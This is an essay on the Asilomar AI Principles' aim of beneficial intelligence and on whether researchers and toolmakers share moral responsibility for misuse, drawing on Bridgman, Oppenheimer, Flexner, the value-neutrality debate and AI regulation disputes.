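# Should AI Research Aim at Beneficial Intelligence, and Do Toolmakers Answer for How Their Tools Are Used?

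## The Asilomar research goal and the meaning of responsibility

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are 23 short statements about how people ought to develop artificial intelligence. They came out of a conference that the institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, organised at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The first principle is that AI research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Beneficial intelligence is AI whose developers aim for good outcomes for people. Undirected intelligence is AI that people pursue for its capability, without first choosing a good purpose. Critics find both phrases vague.

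That sentence raises the questions of what AI research should aim at and whether toolmakers share responsibility when somebody else uses their work to do harm. A toolmaker is anyone who helps create a technology that others use, whether a researcher, an engineer or a firm. Under Principle 9, designers and builders of advanced AI are "stakeholders in the moral implications of their use, misuse, and actions", with both a duty and an opportunity to shape those implications. Under Principle 23, developers should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for all of humanity, never for one state or organisation.

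### How the principles came about

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers began drafting the principles before the conference. They read existing reports on the promise and dangers of AI, listed the views these contained on how to manage it, and condensed the list. They then surveyed the attendees and revised the draft based on the answers. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles, added several, reworded others and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same principle. The attendees gave their views on every version in a final survey. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90 per cent of participants. The organisers report this figure themselves, and do not describe it as a threshold they had set in advance.

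Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), by a blogger who attended, gives a less solemn account. Most of the principles struck him as "generic platitudes", and he found it very funny to watch brilliant people debate them over lunch. At his own table, a philosophy professor explained the moral idea behind each proposal and led the group to an answer, but the blogger heard that other tables "did everything short of come to blows". The two accounts are reasonably compatible, because near-unanimity is easier to reach on a general principle than on what it requires of anyone. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist and philosopher who studies moral judgment, acknowledged to the institute's interviewer in Conn (2017), *Joshua Greene Interview*, that the drafters wanted principles general enough to agree on but specific enough not to be empty.

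Before the end of January, the technology news site GeekWire reported that more than 800 people had signed the Asilomar principles, including Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Jeff Dean also signed, as did Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, according to The Irish Times' *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk endorse new AI code*. The institute's page now shows 5,720 signatures. Figures in a 2023 analysis for the California State Assembly suggest that slightly under a third of the signatories are AI researchers.

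Not every signatory fully agreed with the principles. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed and then told the Future of Life Institute that one principle bothered him because he took it to imply that superhuman AI was close. Signing was also not binding. California's legislature endorsed the principles in August 2018, but even the institute's announcement, *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), acknowledges that they create no enforceable rules.

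### Russell's bridge and Greene's tools

In December 2017 the institute published *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the first principle by Ariel Conn, who had interviewed several of the people involved. Conn (2017) complained of a culture among AI researchers that accepts too easily that developers are not responsible for how others use their products. Conn quoted Stuart Russell, who said no civil engineer could get away with saying "I just design the bridge; someone else can worry about whether it stays up."

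Greene agreed. He told Conn that it is no excuse to say "I just make tools" and leave it to others whether the tools do good or ill. Anyone who helps make such powerful things has a duty to do what they can to push them in a generally beneficial direction. His reason was partly political. If the outcome is always somebody else's problem, events follow the easiest path, which gives more power to the already powerful. In the full interview, he described how people pass responsibility along. Engineers see their job as making the thing work, and managers see theirs as the next quarterly report. Managers point to the lawmakers, the lawmakers point to a commission, and people from the companies fill the commission.

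Russell and Greene made slightly different points. A bridge that falls down has failed at the one thing its designer set out to do, whereas Greene's toolmaker may have built something that works perfectly but that someone else misuses. Russell's comparison is therefore a good argument that AI developers should answer for systems that malfunction or pursue the wrong goals. Conn applied it to misuse, where it is much weaker, since few people would blame a civil engineer because bank robbers escaped over the bridge. Greene's remark does cover misuse, but he asserted a duty to push in a good direction and left open how much blame a toolmaker deserves when that effort fails.

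Greene made his remark about tools while discussing Principle 1, which concerns the goal of research, but most of what he said belongs under Principle 9, which concerns who answers for use. People often accept both principles, but a person can accept one without the other. A public funder who pays only for AI projects with a clear benefit to patients accepts the Asilomar research goal, yet she may think that whoever misuses the published results bears all the blame. A mathematician might reject the research goal because he thinks research goes best when researchers follow their curiosity and nobody picks its purpose in advance. He might still believe that a colleague who discovers an easy way to build a weapon must take care over what to publish, and will be partly to blame if he doesn't.

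### Kinds of responsibility

A good part of the confusion arises because people use the word "responsibility" for several different things. To be causally responsible for an event is to be one of its causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket that was responsible for a car breaking down. Moral responsibility is the relation to an act or outcome that makes praise or blame fitting. A person, like the gasket, can be causally responsible without being morally responsible. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect. It is doubtful that anyone should blame them for it.

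That case is a problem for an argument that Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed the principles, made in Conn (2017), *Patrick Lin Interview*. Lin said that scientists are morally as well as causally responsible for their inventions, because the products and their effects would not exist without them. But the explosion would not have happened without the person at the switch either, so being a necessary cause is not enough to make someone morally responsible. Lin's fuller view is more careful. He granted that dividing the work between engineers, lawyers and ethicists is efficient, and denied only that technologists can hand all of their responsibility to the others.

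Most philosophical accounts ask for three things before they count a person as morally responsible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) sets out:

- a causal connection between the person and the outcome, usually with some control over events;
- knowledge of the possible consequences, or at least the ability to have considered them;
- freedom to choose, so that nothing outside the person settled the matter.

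Toolmakers can struggle with the first two. The result also depends on what other people do, which weakens toolmakers' control, and users often use a technology in ways its designers never imagined.

Legal responsibility is whatever a court or regulator can enforce, by damages, a fine or prison. It only partly overlaps with moral responsibility. In many countries a manufacturer must pay for injuries from a defective product even if nobody was careless, and the law everywhere permits plenty of bad behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on computing describes an Italian case in which students assaulted a disabled person and uploaded a video of it to YouTube. Google, which owns YouTube, removed the video two months later when the police asked. A judge convicted three Google executives, ruling that the company had taken too few precautions to protect privacy. Critics said that no platform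 could realistically approve every upload. Others thought it would be immoral for Google to escape liability for harm caused by a profitable business. An appeals court acquitted the executives in 2012, but the acquittal did not change whatever moral responsibility Google had.

Responsibility can also be backward-looking or forward-looking. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, through blame or liability, for harm already done, while forward-looking responsibility means having a duty now to prevent harm or bring about good. People commonly divide forward-looking responsibility among themselves. In the Internet Encyclopedia's example, the doctor must prescribe the right drugs and the patient must take them correctly. Principle 9 is largely forward-looking, since it concerns shaping what happens, and so is Greene's duty to push. Someone could accept both the principle and Greene's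 duty and still doubt that toolmakers deserve blame for particular misuses.

The two kinds of responsibility affect each other, though, and philosophers disagree about how. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that the only purpose of blame and punishment is to influence future conduct. In his view, the responsible person is whoever should be punished or rewarded so that people behave better. J. J. C. Smart defended a similar position in 1961. If they are right, society has reason to blame toolmakers whenever doing so will make other toolmakers more careful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, critics object that the same reasoning could, in exceptional cases, justify blaming people known to be innocent.

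Blame could also have the opposite effect in practice. *Varieties of responsibility*, a paper on innovators, treats it as evident that people who face blame for product failures become less willing to learn about the defects and to take on forward-looking duties. Both effects are plausible. Which is stronger is a factual question, and the answer may well differ between a firm with a legal department and a doctoral student who has posted some code.

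How much someone is to blame also depends on their state of mind. A person who intends a harm acts in order to cause it. A reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, while a negligent person creates one without noticing it, when they should have. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, what good the act does, and how burdensome precautions would be. What someone should have noticed depends on what people in the field knew at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a programmer who released a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, as an experiment. It spread far faster than he expected, and he lost control of it. Nobody would accept that excuse today, but worms were then fairly new, and Friedman, who discussed the case in 1990, asked whether he was negligent if the consequences were truly unanticipated.

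### A fake photograph and four parties

A hypothetical case shows how these terms apply to AI. A university team publishes a photo-editing method designed to restore damaged photographs. The user marks part of a picture, and the software repaints that part to match the rest. A lab uses the method to train a model, and a firm puts the model into a photo app. The firm is the deployer, meaning the organization that puts an AI system into use. A user of the app then uses a picture of a classmate to make a fake nude of her and shares it.

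| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| University team | The method can repaint any part of a photograph, clothing included. It did not know who would take the method up. | Before publication, whether to release the code, and with what warnings. Afterwards, very little. |
| Lab | Its training pictures included nudes. It never tested whether the model would undress a clothed person. | The choice of training pictures, the tests, and the terms on which it supplied the model. |
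| Firm | Several people had already complained that users were making fake nudes with the app. | It could have blocked such requests, closed accounts or withdrawn the feature. |
| User | The classmate had not agreed. | Whether to make the picture at all. |

All four are causally responsible, since each contributed to this particular picture. For the first three it is a downstream harm, one that occurs after the maker has released a result, model or product. The user made the picture on purpose, and if he meant to humiliate her, he intended the harm as well. If he thought of it as a joke, he was reckless at the least. The firm looks reckless too, because it had received the complaints and kept the feature running, though a filter would have cost it little.

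The lab may have been negligent, because it created a risk that an ordinary test would have revealed. If it had run the test, seen the result and supplied the model anyway, it would have been reckless, which is usually worse. So a lab that never tests can seem less blameworthy than one that tests and carries on, an awkward result that gives labs a reason not to test. One solution is to treat testing as a forward-looking duty in its own right, which the lab breached when it skipped the test, whether or not any classmate was later harmed.

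The university team's responsibility is the hardest to judge. The team aimed at something good, so it followed the first Asilomar principle, but harm came anyway. Whether it was negligent depends partly on when it published. If newspapers had already been writing about fake nudes for a year, it is hard to deny that someone in the group should have thought of them. If the method was the first of its kind, the team is more like the person at the switch. Even if it was not to blame for the first fake, it could have a forward-looking duty to help build a detector, because its members probably know better than anyone what traces the method leaves in a picture.

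## The view that makers supply tools and users answer for them

The university team in the photo-editing case can argue that it published a way to repair pictures, and that somebody else decided to use it to make a fake nude image of a classmate. Scientists and engineers have long defended themselves this way, and some of them, with help from philosophers, have given serious arguments for the defense. These arguments support different conclusions, so a person could accept one and reject the rest.

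The view that users answer for how tools are used can defend a maker who meant something harmless or good when other people used the tool for harm, but not a maker who wanted the harm. Ian Barbour, in *Applied Science And Human Welfare*, a chapter on Christian ethics for scientists, imagines a crime syndicate that asks a biochemist for a poison no autopsy would detect. A biochemist who supplies it so that the syndicate can kill people is an accomplice. The philosopher Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, treats it as the bare minimum that people answer for what they intend to bring about.

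### Bridgman's objection to a special duty

Percy Bridgman was a Harvard physicist who won the 1946 Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures. In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, he told an audience that responsibility for the atomic bomb fell on "the government and people who called for its creation" and not on the scientist, according to the Harvard student newspaper's report, *Prof Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945). He made his full case in a 1947 paper, when many physicists felt guilty about the bomb and thought their profession owed the world something.

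Bridgman carefully defined the duty he rejected as a moral obligation on scientists to make sure that society puts their discoveries to good use (Jalloh, 2024, *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*). He noticed that if scientists have this duty, society has a right to demand that they fulfill it, and presumably to punish them when they fail.

Bridgman had several reasons for denying society that right. He argued that nobody expects a man who mines iron ore to think about everything that people will make from iron. A scientist who had to guarantee that his work was used well would spend his life running between "some kind of a forecasting bureau" and the offices of Washington, lobbying for laws to control those uses. Bridgman said he was competent at neither forecasting nor lobbying. He also thought the demand unfair, because it would extract extra service from one group merely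 because its members were able to provide it. Jalloh connects this with Bridgman's libertarian politics, in which people have no claim on their neighbors' labor without agreement. Finally, Bridgman thought that understanding nature takes everything a person has, so anyone who attempts it can "accept no handicaps".

Somebody still has to control how tools are used, and Bridgman assigned this responsibility to politicians and policymakers, who already decide which research to fund and which industries to regulate.

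The forecasting bureau is a very good argument against the duty as he defined it, because nobody could guarantee that society will use every discovery well. It does little to rule out smaller duties, such as spending an afternoon considering the obvious misuses of some code before publishing it. The comparison with the miner is also less helpful than it looks. The miner has no reason to think about the uses of iron because there are thousands of them and his own ore makes no difference to any. If he learned that all his ore was going into one illegal weapon, few people would tell him to keep digging and leave the matter to the federal government.

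Bridgman also had a personal stake in the question. Jalloh describes how Bridgman volunteered for war work with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and measured how uranium and plutonium behave under great pressure. That kind of work contributed directly to the design of bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. His audience in 1945 probably did not know this, because the records of his experiments stayed secret until 1974 and he denied any direct involvement when he won the Nobel Prize. His stake is a reason to examine his argument closely, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

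In practice, Bridgman took on a good deal of responsibility. In March 1946, before the American bomb tests at Bikini Atoll, he wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe about the possibility that the ocean might explode. He feared the public would later discover that the scientists' argument against this had been weak, and would suppress science in revenge. That worried him more than the explosion, which would not much affect "a world of dead men". In 1955 he signed the Russell–Einstein manifesto, a warning by prominent scientists about hydrogen bombs. Jalloh argues that Bridgman objected to duties that society imposes, but was happy for individuals to take them on freely.

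Jalloh also defends Bridgman in a way that depends less on his politics. A chess player who makes a weak move to help her opponent learn has failed as a chess player, although she may have succeeded as a teacher. Similarly, a scientist judging a theory should consider only the aim of understanding, whatever else matters to her as a person. This is plausible for judging theories, but a scientist must also decide whether to publish a method or join a weapons project, and there she acts as a citizen and a colleague as well. If the argument is sound, it protects scientists' conclusions far more than their decisions about what to release. Douglas replies that scientists keep the ordinary duties not to be reckless or negligent.

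### Oppenheimer's doubt that responsibility does any good

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, had been Bridgman's student at Harvard. In a 1947 lecture he said that the physicists "have known sin", which people usually quote as a confession. The same lecture contains one of the best-known statements of the opposite attitude. Oppenheimer (1948), in *Physics in the Contemporary World*, held that a scientist's true responsibility is "to the integrity and vigor of his science". He added a responsibility, perhaps a collective one, to communicate the truths that scientists find.

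One of his reasons was that no scientist can judge what his work will eventually do for other people, except that sound work will produce knowledge. Physics produces both useful things and weapons with "an apparently chaotic unpredictability". He also thought that wider responsibility had been very ineffective and was bound to remain so, amounting to little more than telling learned people to be "properly uncomfortable". At its worst, he thought, it gave scientists an excuse to intrude into fields where they lacked experience, knowledge and the patience to acquire them.

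Oppenheimer said it would be "a tragic naivete" to see scientific integrity as any insurance that people will use science for good. He said he would not argue against scientists assuming responsibility for the results of their work, but he mostly doubted that this would achieve anything. Bridgman, by contrast, thought society had no right to demand this responsibility.

That is a factual claim, and the history of the bomb provides evidence for and against it. Barbour recounts that in June 1945 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. The government destroyed two cities without doing so. But after the war, scientists campaigned for civilian rather than military control of atomic energy in the United States, and they won. In both cases they acted as a group, through politics. Oppenheimer's pessimism is more convincing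 about a lone scientist who hopes to control what happens to a published result.

Oppenheimer seems to have changed his emphasis later. In a 1957 lecture at Harvard, he said that scientists have a responsibility to make sure society considers the larger implications of policy decisions (*Oppenheimer Stresses Scientists' Responsibilities in Policy Making*, The Harvard Crimson). Official opinion has moved in the same direction. Douglas (2021) finds in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* that recent statements on the duties of scientists tie the freedom to do research to social responsibility, whereas the predominant view in the late twentieth century set the two against each other.

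### Useless knowledge and a deceptive maze

While Bridgman and Oppenheimer were concerned with who answers for the use of research, the American educator Abraham Flexner was concerned with its aims, and he thought research should often have no practical aim. Flexner was the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which gave eminent scholars time to think without teaching duties.

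Flexner (1939), in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, recalls a conversation with George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who planned to spend his fortune on education in useful subjects. When Flexner asked him to name the most useful scientist in the world, Eastman chose Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner answered that Marconi was "inevitable" and that the real credit belonged to James Clerk Maxwell, who in 1865 made abstruse calculations about electricity and magnetism, and Heinrich Hertz, who later detected the waves that Maxwell's theory predicted. He said neither man was looking for a use. Flexner wanted to abolish the word "use". He admitted that this would free some "harmless cranks" and waste "some precious dollars", but thought the gain was worth far more.

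Robbert Dijkgraaf, a later director of Flexner's institute, wrote in an introduction to the essay that Flexner "unintentionally enabled" the nuclear and digital revolutions by founding it. This is good evidence that curiosity can have enormous practical effects, but it also suggests that the effects are no more reliably beneficial than those of directed research.

Flexner's examples are a weak basis for a general policy because he picked only successes. He did not count the researchers who followed their curiosity and found nothing useful, or the useful discoveries by people who were trying to make something useful. Oppenheimer, who was not hostile to pure science, said in his lecture that science had often developed in response to technological and even economic needs.

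The argument from Flexner's essay to the view that makers don't answer for uses has another problem. If Maxwell deserves the credit for radio even though he never had it in mind, it is hard to see why that lack of intention should free him from all blame for what people do with it. One can reply that Flexner was crediting an intellectual achievement, which is different from moral praise. That seems right, but then the story of Marconi and Maxwell has no bearing on moral responsibility.

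Computer scientists have since found experimental support for part of Flexner's idea. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) worked on evolutionary computation, in which a program creates many candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats. The score normally measures how close a candidate is to the goal, but some problems are deceptive, meaning that better scores lead into a dead end. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out, so you first have to push them further in.

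Their main experiment used a small neural network to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In the ordinary version of the search, a robot scored better the closer it finished to the goal. The hard maze had a dead end next to the goal, separated from it by a wall. Robots that headed for the goal scored well but got stuck in the dead end, because the route to the goal first led away from it.

In the other version, which Lehman and Stanley call novelty search, the score ignored the goal. A robot scored well if it finished somewhere that earlier robots had not. More exactly, the novelty of a robot *x* was the average distance between its finishing point and the *k* nearest finishing points of other robots, past and present:

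novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, *n*₁) + dist(*x*, *n*₂) + … + dist(*x*, *n*ₖ)]

Here *n*₁ to *n*ₖ are those nearest neighbors. The program checked whether a robot had reached the goal only so that it could stop when one had. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for the search for the goal. In a separate task, novelty search also produced simulated two-legged walkers that went significantly further.

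The result refutes the assumption that rewarding progress toward a goal is always the best way to reach it. Lehman and Stanley add, as a rule of thumb, that more ambitious goals are more likely to mislead the search. If that holds outside computer simulations, it matters for science because science has ambitious goals.

Still, a maze experiment is limited evidence for a research policy. Lehman and Stanley chose a maze that would mislead a search for the goal, and they say that novelty search is "not a panacea". It worked partly because the walls limited where the robots could finish. When they opened the outer wall, so that robots could wander into empty space, novelty search rarely found the goal and lost its clear advantage. Science looks more like the open maze, since there are endless new things to study and most of them are of no interest.

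The experimenters also had a purpose throughout. They picked the maze, decided what counted as a new behavior, and recognized success when it came. A funder can do much the same by paying for curiosity-driven research in biology and watching for anything that might help patients. This is compatible with the Asilomar research goal, which sets a broad purpose and doesn't require anyone to score each project by its progress toward it. The experiment does count against judging every grant by its immediate benefit.

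The score also didn't measure harm. A simulated robot can finish in an odd corner without hurting anyone, but a laboratory that investigates every obscure question in virology might hurt people. So even if undirected research is the best way to make discoveries, somebody may have to rule out a few lines of research, and it is still unclear who answers for the discoveries.

### Where the values are

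The next argument starts from the nature of artifacts. The value-neutrality thesis is the claim that technologies carry no moral values and that only their uses can be good or bad. Gun owners often express it by saying that guns don't kill people, and defenders of the chatbot Grok have compared it to a pen. The philosopher Joseph Pitt has defended the thesis with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

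1. Values are things that motivate people to act.
2. If an artifact contained values, people could identify them in it by some observable characteristic.
3. Nobody has found any such characteristic.
4. Therefore artifacts contain no values, and the values involved in making and using them belong to people.

An engineer can weigh a bridge, measure it and test its steel, but no test will show that it is generous or cruel. Pitt accepts that its builders had ends in mind. In his account, every decision involves values, so the builders' values influenced each choice they made, but those values remained in the builders. Critics mostly attack the second premise, arguing that an object can have a moral character because of how it fits into people's lives.

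If Pitt is right, nobody should blame the bridge, but that doesn't settle whether the engineer is to blame. His account makes it rather easy to hold makers responsible, because it treats design as a series of choices by people with values, and people are praised and blamed for their choices. In the fake-photograph case, the firm can be blamed for deciding to leave the feature running after the complaints, even though the app itself contains no malice.

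The thesis would excuse the maker only if it also covered consequences. An essay published by the IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technologies, discusses a version that does, which the philosopher David Morrow states in order to attack it. In this version, a new technology can have bad consequences only if people have vicious preferences about using it, or if decent users act out of ignorance.

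Even this does not clear the maker, because of the part about ignorance. Morrow's own example is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960. The women who took it didn't know the danger because the manufacturer had sold it as safe, and nobody blames them for not knowing. When users do harm because they don't know something, the maker is often the one who should have told them.

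According to the IEET essay, the value-neutrality thesis comforts inventors and engineers and also seems to favor a general policy of free and open innovation, in which users determine the consequences. But a person can support such a policy without any theory about values in artifacts, and many AI researchers do.

### Regulating uses instead of technology

In 2024 California's legislature debated a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, objected in his newsletter, *The Batch*, that the bill regulated a general technology when it should have regulated applications. He compared AI with an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if motor makers had to answer for every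 harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly said on social media that if developers were liable for bad uses of products built from their technology, they would stop developing it. The governor vetoed the bill.

LeCun had signed the Asilomar principles, and there is no contradiction in this. Someone can want AI research to aim at benefit and think that the law should deal with misuse at the point where it happens. There are decent reasons for doing so. A hospital that uses a model to read X-rays knows its patients, its equipment and what a mistake would cost, and the developer knows none of this. An inspector can test whether the X-ray system misses tumors, while it is much harder to say what it would mean for a general model to be safe for everything. Heavy duties on developers would also fall hardest on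 small groups and on those who give their work away. (Meta was then giving away its own models, so LeCun's employer had something to lose.)

The argument is weakest when no application stands between the tool and its user. Ng's motor has to be built into something, such as a bomb, before it can hurt many people, and the bomb's builder is an obvious person to regulate. A general-purpose model can help with a recipe or a cyberattack in the same chat window, without another firm first turning it into a product. European lawmakers faced a version of this problem. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law sorted systems mainly by intended use, but the law passed in 2024 also has separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models.

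The argument, if sound, shows where legal duties do the most good. It concerns backward-looking liability and regulation, and largely does not address moral responsibility. It also doesn't put the whole burden on users. In the fake-photograph case, a law on applications would apply to the firm that ran the app as well as to the boy who made the picture. Both used the university team's method, though only the boy is a user in the ordinary sense.

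Open-source licensing rules also leave the choice of use to users. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept licenses that restrict the fields in which people may use a program. It gives business and genetic research as examples of such fields, and it mainly wanted to stop licenses from excluding commercial users. The rule also helps programmers, who routinely combine code from hundreds of projects. If every author banned the uses they disliked, nobody could keep track of which uses the combined code allowed. The initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI likewise requires that anyone be allowed to use a system for any purpose without asking permission.

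So if the university team wants to release its method as open source, it can't ban fake nudes in the license. But the rule doesn't make the fakes legal or oblige the team to release anything. The team could choose a more restrictive license and give up the name "open source", or withhold the most dangerous part of the code. If it chooses an open license, it gives up a means of control, and whether that is reasonable depends on what the team could have known about the likely uses.

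## The view that builders of powerful tools cannot be neutral

Most philosophers of technology reject Pitt's claim that artifacts carry no values. Rejecting it does not establish that toolmakers must answer for the harm their tools do. That makers have no general excuse is a separate claim, which could be true even if tools were neutral. Someone might think that a gun embodies violence and still forgive the foundry worker who cast its barrel without knowing what it was. The same person might blame a researcher for mailing a vial of virus to a stranger, even if she thinks the virus is just matter.

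### Pitt's two premises

In *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014), Pitt relied on two premises, that people could identify an artifact's values by observation if it had any, and that nobody can. Boaz Miller disputes both in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021). On the first, he says Pitt confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can detect it. A blind woman may admire excellence in archery and collect archers' memorabilia without being able to recognize a good archer. Cities put high bars between the seats of benches so that homeless people can't lie down, and most passers-by never notice. Miller thinks built-in values are so effective partly because people overlook them.

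Sybren Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, also rejects Pitt's conclusion, but he thinks these examples fail. The blind woman could learn a lot from how an archer talks or how long the archer takes to shoot. More importantly, "identifiable" has to mean identifiable by somebody with the right skills. A programmer could tell from the source code of X, formerly Twitter, whether it boosts its owner's posts, even though most people could not. To refute the premise, Miller would need an artifact containing a value that nobody could ever identify, and it is hard to see how he would know the value was there.

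Heyndels seems right about this, so the dispute depends on the second premise. Miller answers that premise with cases in which people can plainly see values in an object or its plans. The designers of a computer game that taught girls to program wrote autonomy and gender equity into their design documents. A road sign that warns of danger serves safety through its shape and reflective surface as well as its words. Heyndels replies that Pitt can accept this and still say that the message makes no difference to the metal and paint.

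Miller also offers a test, which he calls the Values-Principle. An artifact embodies a value if it meets three conditions:

- it has a function that is value-laden;
- it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively;
- nothing else could reasonably justify those features.

Miller's example is a 2018 claim that Apple's iPhone XS used a custom chip to recognize selfies and smooth out wrinkles. If some part of the chip had no use except making faces more attractive, he would say that it embodies a view of how faces ought to look. He offers the test as a sufficient condition, so an artifact that fails it may still embody a value.

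Heyndels's own answer to Pitt is that an artifact is more than a physical object. A physicist's description of a hammer gives its mass and shape but leaves out what it is for, and without knowing that, nobody can say the hammer is broken. People make artifacts to do something, so artifacts have functions. Researchers routinely identify functions. Biologists work out what hearts do, and historians use letters and plans to discover why somebody built a wall. Sociologists even find functions that nobody intended, such as a totem pole's role in holding a tribe together.

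If artifacts have functions, they can also have values, because people can morally approve or condemn what a designer meant an artifact to do and check whether most users do that with it. Dutch engineers built sea dikes to protect people from floods, and the dikes do so. The Nazis built gas chambers to murder people and used them for that. In both cases, the evidence of a moral value is as good as historical evidence gets. An artifact's value can change, because it depends on use as well as the original plan. Heyndels cites dynamite, which people have used to kill, although by most accounts Alfred Nobel did not intend this.

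This is the best reply to Pitt, but it relies on evidence from archives and records of use. Pitt could say that this evidence reveals the values of builders and users, and he never denied that they have values. Heyndels partly agrees with Pitt, because he traces the values in artifacts back to what people do or culpably fail to notice. The remaining disagreement can look like one about wording.

Miller thinks more is at stake, because things outlast the people who make them. The New York subway has many staircases and few elevators, and passengers in wheelchairs still suffer from choices its designers made generations ago. A city can change its attitude to disabled people much faster than it can add elevators. This is a good reason to design carefully, but it doesn't quite refute Pitt, who could call the stairs a lasting effect of an old decision.

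### Why a single counterexample is enough

Pitt's thesis is easy to refute because it is so strong. He says that artifacts *cannot* embody values, which Heyndels writes out as "Necessarily, technological artifacts do not embody moral values." This claim covers every possible artifact, so one possible exception refutes it, even if nobody has ever built that artifact. If a gas chamber embodies a moral value, for example, the thesis is false.

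But even if it is false, many tools could still be neutral. Heyndels notes that critics can accept that some of the usual examples are neutral. A hammer or a spreadsheet might well be. Someone could also fall back on the weaker thesis that every artifact embodies conflicting values that cancel out, though Heyndels doubts that anyone could make sense of adding up values this way.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi draws a much stronger conclusion in *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral*. He argues that every technology is "double-charged", with a pull toward good and a pull toward evil, and that designing any technology is therefore a moral act. The example of the gas chamber can't establish this, because a claim about all technology also has to be true of paper clips.

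### The low bridges of Long Island

The most famous example in this debate is the group of some two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, near New York City, that Langdon Winner described in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). A few had only nine feet of clearance at the curb. Winner said that Robert Moses, who built much of the city's infrastructure between the 1920s and the 1970s, made them low to keep buses off his parkways. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly traveled by bus, would have trouble reaching the beaches. Winner took his evidence from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, which quotes the planner Lee Koppelman as saying that Moses "made sure that buses would never be able to use his goddamned parkways".

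Other scholars doubt the story. The sociologist Bernward Joerges, in *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (1999), concluded that it "turns out to be counterfactual". Buses could reach the beaches by many other roads, and Jones Beach still had no Black visitors, so the bridges can't have kept them away. The French sociologist Bruno Latour, in *Bruno Latour* (2022), an article in the architecture magazine Domus, accepted that Moses meant to keep trucks off the parkways but called the racial reading "pure ideology".

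Joerges reports in *Scams Cannot be Busted* that Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, who treated the story as an urban legend, would not side with him either. Winner has stood by the story, repeating it in his preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*.

The dispute hardly matters for the strong thesis because, as Heyndels points out, an imaginary Moses who built low bridges to keep Black people off a beach would serve equally well as an example. He adds that the dispute itself counts against Pitt, since historians are arguing from evidence about what a bridge was for, as one would expect if functions are identifiable.

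The accuracy of the story matters a great deal to anyone who wants to blame Moses, and also to anyone who hopes to judge a technology by looking at it. Latour warned that it is always difficult to read a designer's intention from a design. His example is the back stairs of Paris apartment houses, which nineteenth-century architects added to keep servants apart from families and which students later used.

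### What a design makes easier

Another argument against neutrality does not depend on anyone's intentions. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Iason Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi (2021) observe that a new technology makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely, and rules some out entirely. They conclude that no technology "of scale" is neutral in the sense of leaving the balance of possible outcomes unchanged. According to the IEET essay, critics of the gun slogan similarly argue that although a gun needs somebody to fire it, the presence of guns greatly raises the chance of one kind of killing.

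Some philosophers go further and argue that a gun changes the person who holds it. Miller is cautious about this claim, partly because the M-16 rifle he carried for about three years of military service in a non-combat role felt like "a heavy broomstick". But the American educator Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, wrote that it made him feel like a superhero and that he knew he would sooner or later pull the trigger. A case against neutrality that depended on how a gun feels would therefore hold for Canada but not for Miller. The statistical claim avoids this problem because it concerns what happens when many people have guns.

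Still, the statistical claim is weaker than it sounds. An earthquake also changes the balance of outcomes, and nobody says that earthquakes have values. Torben Swoboda and Lode Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, suggest a better standard. A technology is laden with a value if its design alone gives good reason to expect that using it will bring about results in line with that value. A sea dike meets this standard easily. A hammer probably doesn't, because its design gives no reason to expect a house rather than a cracked skull. (One might say that houses are far more common, but that is a fact about people.)

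### AI systems that rank their options

Swoboda and Lauwaert argue that AI is a particularly hard case for Pitt's claim that artifacts lack values. In Pitt's account, a value is the endorsement of some state of affairs that motivates people to act, and values guide decisions by ranking the options. A bridge has no values because it makes no decisions. But an AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal in some environment without step-by-step instructions, does rank options and choose among them. If its designers can make it rank them by how honest or harmful they are, it seems to have values.

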